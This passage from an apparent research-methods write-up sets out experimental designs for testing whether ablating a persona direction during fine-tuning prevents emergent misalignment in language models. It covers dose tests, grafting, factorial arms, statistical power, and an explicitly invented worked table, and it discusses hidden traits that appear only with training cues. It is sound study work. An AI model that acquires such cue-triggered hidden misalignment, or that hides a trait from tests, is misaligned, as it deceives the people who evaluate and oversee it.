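Measuring the dose needed to restore the behaviour is a quicker test because it requires no training. The restoration test can be adapted for this, but with a different pass mark. Showing that an edit removed something requires a larger dose than the original model needs, whereas showing that training never built the trait requires about the same dose, because the original model can already become misaligned under injection. A hidden trait that uses the direction should lower the dose.

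| What happened | Relearning on new harmful data | Dose needed to restore the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The trait never formed | As fast as in the original model | Same as in the original model |
| The trait formed but is hidden | Faster | Lower |
| The model was pushed away from the trait | Slower | Higher |

Nadaf tested doses 0.075 apart, which is too coarse to detect a modest difference. The researcher should also repeat the test with prompts in the format of the training data. If a trait appears only with a cue, the model may respond normally to injection on ordinary questions but need almost no dose to show the trait when the cue is present.

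With the weights of both arms to hand, a researcher can also move gradually from one to the other:

θ(a) = θ_on + a(θ_off − θ_on),

where θ_on comes from training with the intervention, θ_off from ordinary training, and a runs from 0 to 1. In the two-cue model, every point on this line fits the training data perfectly, while the output on the conflicting input falls smoothly from +1 to −0.8. The two arms are then points in one valley of equally good solutions, and the intervention only selected among them. If the training loss of a language model rose sharply in the middle, the arms would have reached solutions that don't mix, and the halfway models would reveal little about either. Misalignment that climbs steeply near one end would show which part of the path to examine.

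Grafting is a more specific test, in which the researcher takes one part of the ordinary arm's weight change, such as the part that reads the persona direction, and adds it to the ablated model. If misalignment appears, that part is sufficient to cause it, given everything else the ablated model learned. The reverse graft replaces the same part of the ordinary model with the ablated model's version, to test whether that part is necessary for misalignment in the ordinary model. Grafts of equal size from the random control and from an arm trained on harmless data show whether any change of that kind would have the same effect.

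Weight changes that developed separately don't always combine well, though. Grafting w1 = 0.3 into the ablated two-cue model gives an output of 1.9 on (3, 1), nearly double what either parent produces. Nadaf trained four language-model adapters on different kinds of bad data, and each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 109 to 123 nats. Adding all four weight changes together raised it by 116 nats, less than three of the four did individually. A graft that does nothing is therefore weak evidence, but one that restores misalignment when the control grafts don't is strong evidence.

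### What would count for and against formation

The strongest evidence for the formation claim would be a weight change that appears in ordinary training and has the effect the claim describes. Across checkpoints of the ordinary arm, the weight change's estimated effect on v·h, or the strength with which later layers respond to v, should grow along with the misalignment, and it should grow much less in training on harmless data. The ablated arm should learn the narrow task without this change, and adding it to that arm's weights should bring the misalignment back. Only the prediction about harmless data has been tested, and the LoRA models trained on insecure code satisfy it.

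An ordinary model that becomes misaligned with no increase in either quantity would count clearly against the claim. So would a successful graft made only of weight changes that neither raise the activation along v nor alter how the model responds to it. A small share written along v would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because training can affect the activation along v indirectly. A large share also proves little, as the write core showed.

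If the ablated arm did become misaligned, its weights could still be evidence about ordinary training. If the new route to misalignment is much larger than the old one, or slower to form, that would suggest ordinary training used the direction because it was easier to learn. If the new route is just as small and quick to form, and is already present in the ordinary model, the direction was probably only one of several ways to the same behaviour.

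## Combining the runs into one experiment

None of the tests described so far rules out every rival explanation, so a researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about formation has to run several of them on the same model and data. A model with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters is small enough to train dozens of times with LoRA and large enough to show emergent misalignment. Statisticians have already developed designs for combining experiments that manipulate a mediator, and these are a good starting point.

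### Two designs from experiments on people

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that randomizing only the treatment, as experiments usually do, isn't enough to tell even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions. A common remedy is to show in one experiment that the treatment changes the mediator and in another that the mediator changes the outcome, but this also fails because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment may not be the people whose outcome responds to the mediator.

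In the parallel design, the researcher splits the participants into two experiments. One randomizes only the treatment and gives the total effect. The other randomizes the treatment and also sets the mediator, which gives the direct effect at each fixed value of the mediator. Subtracting the average direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, provided that treatment and mediator don't interact in any individual.

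It isn't enough for the interaction to be zero on average. Suppose treatment switches the mediator on in half the participants, and they do well with treatment only if the mediator is on and without treatment only if it is off. In the other half, treatment switches the mediator off, and they do well with treatment only if it is off and without treatment only if it is on. Everyone does well with or without treatment, so the total effect is zero, and the subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero. But any treated person would do badly if the mediator took its untreated value, so the true indirect effect is as large as it can be.

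The crossover design avoids this assumption. Each participant goes through one condition while the researcher records the mediator, then through the opposite condition with the mediator held at the recorded value. For someone who starts untreated, the second outcome is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment with the mediator at its untreated value. The design requires that the first period not affect the second, but with people it often does.

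Both designs also need what Imai and colleagues call consistency, meaning that a mediator value has the same effect whether it arises naturally or the researcher imposes it. Their example is an experiment that used magnetic pulses to suppress a brain region while people decided whether to accept unfair offers. The assumption was more believable there because every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether the pulses were real.

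### The same designs with training runs

For fine-tuning, the unit is a run with a given seed, the treatment is harmful or harmless data, and the mediator is the component of the activations along v over the whole run. The parallel design then needs four arms, and its estimate of the indirect effect is

[Y(bad) − Y(good)] − [Y(bad, ablated) − Y(good, ablated)].

Nadaf trained three of the four. The missing arm is ordinary training on harmless data with the same recipe.

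The no-interaction assumption would fail if misalignment developed along v in some seeds and along another direction in others, so researchers should report the result for each seed as well as the mean. They can also test part of the assumption by holding the component at two different constants on both datasets. If changing the constant changes misalignment by different amounts on the two datasets, treatment and mediator interact.

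Carry-over is the main worry in a crossover trial, but it disappears here because both periods can start from copies of the same weights. The main worry becomes consistency, since forcing a value changes the gradient and no dummy apparatus can keep that change from reaching the optimizer. The manipulation can also affect the outcome along other paths. For example, the hallucination vector of Tang and colleagues changed refusal far more than hallucination.

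### Crossing the forward pass with learning

Full ablation removes v from the activations and also stops the model from learning to use v, which is the gradient problem. A factorial design treats these two effects as separate factors and switches each on and off independently.

The researcher can ablate only the forward pass by using the detached projection from the concept-ablation experiments, but this also keeps later weights from learning to read v.

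Blocking only the learning requires two changes. The first removes the component along v from the gradient at every layer, so training doesn't push earlier weights to increase the activation along v. The second prevents later weights from learning to respond to v. With LoRA, this can be done by giving the frozen weights the full activation h and the adapters only Ph, the activation with v removed. The first forward pass is the same as in ordinary training because a standard adapter's B matrix starts at zero. The runs on malicious advice that neutralized the gradient along the evil vector used only the first change.

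This proposed block may be incomplete, because the frozen weights already turn v into other features, which the adapters could learn to use more. The researcher therefore needs to ablate v in checkpoints from the blocked runs to see whether reliance on it grew anyway.

The full experiment crosses two settings of the forward pass, two settings of learning, two directions (target and matched random) and two datasets, for 16 combinations. The direction makes no difference when neither operation is on, so there are 14 distinct arms, of which nine are enough to begin with.

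| Data | Direction | Operations on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | None | Neither | Keep |
| Bad | Target | Forward only; learning only; both | Keep all three |
| Bad | Random | Learning only; both | Keep both |
| Bad | Random | Forward only | Run only if the target arm changes misalignment |
| Good | None | Neither | Keep |
| Good | Target | Learning only; both | Keep both |
| Good | Target | Forward only | Drop |
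| Good | Random | All three | Run only if a target arm changes misalignment |

A team that can run only five arms should keep the two ordinary arms and three intervention arms on the bad data: the target arm with learning blocked, the target arm with both operations, and the random arm with learning blocked. The team could then no longer check how the intervention affects harmless training.

The most useful comparison is between blocking learning along the target direction and along a random one, because a shifted forward pass can't explain a difference between those two arms.

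### Replaying a recorded component

The crossover design suggests a further arm, in which the researcher records the component along v in one run and inserts it into another. With c as the recorded value for a token, the activation becomes

h′ = Ph + cv.

The aim is to observe Y(bad, M(good)), the misalignment that bad data would cause if the component along v developed as it does on good data.

The two runs train on different texts, so the researcher can't copy the values from one to the other. At each step, the model training on good advice has to make an extra forward pass over the bad examples that the other model is about to see. The values from that pass show how that model represents harmful text. Storing them for one direction at 48 layers takes only roughly 135 megabytes for 7,049 answers of about 200 tokens each, at two bytes per value.

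The inserted value is a constant, so earlier layers receive Pg, as they do under ablation, and can't learn to produce the component. Passing the full gradient back doesn't fix this, because the hidden component could then drift, as it can under the detached projection.

A sham replay can measure how much the broken gradient affects the results. The researcher records values from an ordinary run on bad data and inserts them into a second run with the same seed and data. If consistency held, the second model would be as misaligned as the first when tested with replay still on. A large gap between them would mean that the broken gradient itself changes the outcome, and the other replay results would then be weak evidence about mediation.

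In the second run, replay supplied the component during training, so the weights did not have to learn to produce it, much as in preventative steering. If the model is misaligned with replay on but well behaved when replay is switched off before the test, its misalignment depends on the supplied component.

Estimating Y(bad, M(good)) with a real replay requires the benignly trained model to keep supplying values during the test. If replay is turned off, the model being tested uses a component that its own training never shaped.

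No published experiment seems to replay a single direction step by step. In the closest test, Singh and colleagues froze a trained first layer inside a new network, which supplied final values throughout training rather than the values from each stage. Replay should therefore stay a secondary arm until someone shows that the sham version works.

### How many runs each arm needs

The experiment compares training procedures, so the unit of replication is the training run. The normal approximation for the number of runs per arm is

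n ≈ 2 · [(z₁ + z₂) · σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With σ = 2.5 points and Δ = 5 points, n is 3.9, or about four runs. The approximation treats σ as known. A t test, which estimates it from the runs, has only about a 65% chance of detecting the difference with four runs per arm, 79% with five and 88% with six.

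A standard deviation of 2.5 points is realistic for emergent misalignment, since it matches that of Drake and Eberstadt's three ordinary runs on bad medical advice (21.8%, 24.0% and 26.8%). But an estimate from three runs is very imprecise, and its 95% interval is 1.3 to nearly 16 points.

Other fine-tuning experiments show how much the noise can vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and its benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than every data or recipe effect they were studying. By the same formula, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports five fine-tunes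 on resampled documents whose results differed little compared with the effects under study. The only safe way to estimate the noise is to run a pilot with the actual recipe.

Sampling more answers from one model doesn't replace more runs. With n runs and m independent answers from each, the variance of an arm's average rate is

σ²/n + p(1 − p)/(nm),

where p is the misalignment rate, and σ here is the spread that would remain if each run's rate were known exactly. Extra answers shrink only the second term. For σ = 2.5 points and p = 25%, the standard errors are as follows.

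| Runs | Answers per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 80,000 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 800 | 1.5 points |

Splitting 800 answers across four runs is better than taking 80,000 from one. A single run also gives no estimate of σ, so its error bar would include the uncertainty about that model but not the variation between models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a study of whether synthetic documents can prevent misalignment from reward hacking, handles this well. Besides intervals over pooled answers, it reports every run and uses a permutation test on the run averages. In a comparison of four runs with five, the two groups' scores didn't overlap. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the test gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/126, or about 0.008.

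By the same arithmetic, a two-sided permutation test with three runs per arm can't give a p-value below 0.1. Nadaf's main arms have three seeds each, and their intervals describe variation across prompts. The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% is large enough to be convincing anyway, but a fall of five points wouldn't be.

Six seeds per arm is a sensible minimum. If every arm uses the same six seeds, researchers can also analyse the differences between arms for each seed, and a two-sided test that flips the signs of those differences can reach a p-value of 0.03. With four seeds, the p-value couldn't go below 0.125. Nine arms with six seeds each need 54 runs, plus the pilot.

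Each run in a random arm should have its own random direction, unlike Nadaf's runs, which shared one subspace. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which ablates randomly chosen attention heads as a control, shows that a single random draw can be unrepresentative. The original draw was typical for one model, but for another it gave 36%, the highest of nine draws, while the other eight averaged about 8%.

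### Decisions to make before training

Suppose the team uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the matched sets of 7,049 bad and good medical answers. The harmless skill is writing every answer in capital letters.

The team should take the target direction from the original model and save it before any of the main runs. They should also choose the layers beforehand, and can use a pilot with separate seeds to do so. Tang and colleagues had no published layer for their 14B model, so they scaled the choice from the 7B model by relative depth, and they note that a poor layer may have affected the results. For ablation, the dose is the fraction of the component removed and the set of layers involved. In this experiment, the team would remove the component completely at every layer and report any weaker dose as exploratory.

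Nadaf set a narrow-task threshold in advance, but the score was based on 824 answers for the ordinary model, 236 for the ablated one and only five for the ablated model trained on sports advice. The team should use a fixed set of narrow-task prompts and score the same number of answers in every arm.

A reasonable decision rule would be:

- The experiment counts only if ordinary training on bad data gives at least 15 points more misalignment than training on good data.
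- The main result is the misalignment with learning blocked along random directions, minus the misalignment with it blocked along the target.
- The results support formation if the lower end of that difference's 95% interval exceeds half the total effect of the bad data. Reliance on the target must also grow in ordinary training on bad data, and grow much less on good data.
- The results count against formation if the upper end is below 5 points and checkpoints confirm that the block kept reliance from growing.
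- There is no verdict on formation if the target arm uses less than 80% as many capitals as the ordinary arm.

The 15-point, 5-point and 80% thresholds are judgements, and another team might choose differently, but whatever their values, they should be fixed before anyone sees the results. The main analysis should also include every run, because dropping those that failed to learn would select on an outcome the intervention might have changed.

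If misalignment persists despite the block, the team should train new detectors on the finished models before concluding that the concept did not contribute. Training can move the concept to a new direction, and Fel and colleagues also found that projecting a concept out can leave information that only a nonlinear detector recovers. Misalignment that returns along a rotated copy of v would refute the claim about this direction but not a broader claim about the persona.

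### A worked verdict

The following results are invented. Each figure is an average over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the arms trained on bad data.

| Data | Direction | Operations on | Misaligned answers | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | None | Neither | 25.0% | 96% |
| Bad | Target | Forward only | 22.0% | 93% |
| Bad | Target | Learning only | 8.0% | 92% |
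| Bad | Target | Both | 3.0% | 90% |
| Bad | Random | Learning only | 24.5% | 95% |
| Bad | Random | Both | 24.0% | 95% |
| Good | None | Neither | 0.5% | 96% |
| Good | Target | Learning only | 0.5% | 95% |
| Good | Target | Both | 0.4% | 94% |

Suppose also that ablating the target in the finished ordinary models lowers misalignment from 25% to 13%. This 12-point reduction grew steadily across checkpoints, and no similar reduction appeared on good data. In the models trained with learning blocked, the same ablation removes only one of the remaining eight points.

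The bad data have a total effect of 24.5 points, so the experiment counts. The main difference is 24.5 − 8.0 = 16.5 points, with a standard error of 2.5 × √(2/6) = 1.44 and a 95% interval of 13.3 to 19.7. Half the total effect is 12.25, so the result passes. The capitals are almost intact, and reliance on the target grew only where it should have. By the rule, the experiment supports the formation claim.

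It supports a partial version, though. About two thirds of the misalignment depended on learning to use this direction, and training produced most of the remaining eight points in some other way. The forward-only arm was three points below ordinary training, with an interval of about −0.2 to 6.2, so altering the activations may have reduced misalignment slightly or not at all. The parallel design's formula gives a larger indirect effect, (25.0 − 0.5) − (3.0 − 0.4) = 21.9 points, but that figure includes any effect full ablation has through changing the forward pass.

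A different result in one arm could change the conclusion. If the arm with learning blocked had given 23% misaligned answers, the difference would be 1.5 points, with an upper limit of 4.7. Full ablation would still prevent nearly all the misalignment, but we would have to reject the explanation that it works by stopping the model from learning to use v. If that arm had stayed at 8% misaligned answers but used capitals only 40% of the time, the block might simply have weakened learning, and the experiment would be inconclusive.

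### From results to claims

Real results won't always be as clear as those in the table. There, "full ablation" means applying both operations throughout training, and effects are measured relative to the random arms.

| Pattern | Prevention | Expression | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation, blocked learning and ablation after training all lower misalignment; the harmless skill survives | Supported | Supported | Supported if reliance grows in ordinary training |
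| Full ablation and ablation after training work; blocked learning doesn't | Supported | Supported | Not supported; refuted as an explanation of prevention if reliance stayed flat |
| Full ablation and blocked learning work; ablation after training doesn't | Supported | Not supported | Possible only as a temporary role during learning |
| Only ablation after training works | Not supported | Supported | Not needed for the behaviour, though ordinary training may still have used the direction |
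| Target and random directions lower misalignment equally | Supported for the operation, not for this direction | Needs its own test | Not supported |
| Misalignment and the harmless skill both disappear | Supported, perhaps through weaker learning | Needs its own test | Undecided |
| Misalignment is absent on ordinary questions but returns with training cues | Supported only without the cues | Test with and without the cues | The trait formed at least conditionally |
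| The intervention raises misalignment | Refuted for this intervention | Needs its own test | Undecided |

The last row covers reversals like the one Drake and Eberstadt found when they steered a model away from its persona direction. A reversal doesn't support formation by itself, so the team should run the same intervention on good data.

### When only one large run is affordable

A company may be able to train its largest model only once, with the intervention on. Without an ordinary run for comparison, it can't claim even prevention for that model. It also has no misaligned version in which to test expression. Adding the direction to the finished model would show that the direction can produce misbehaviour, but not that the model would have learned to use it if trained without the intervention.

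The company can still run the nine arms on smaller models with samples of the same data. It could also save a late checkpoint of the large run and continue from it in two short branches, one with the intervention and one without. The difference between the branches would estimate the intervention's effect over that last stretch of training, but not how the large run would have gone if the intervention had never been used.

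A defensible claim needs at least three parts. Suppose the large model gave no misaligned answers to 83 independent clusters of prompts, some in the format of the training data. The company could say that failures probably affect fewer than 3.6% of similar prompts. It could add that the same intervention reduced misalignment in smaller models by a stated amount relative to random directions, with an interval based on runs. It should also state that nobody knows how the large model would have behaved without the intervention, or whether it would have used this direction.
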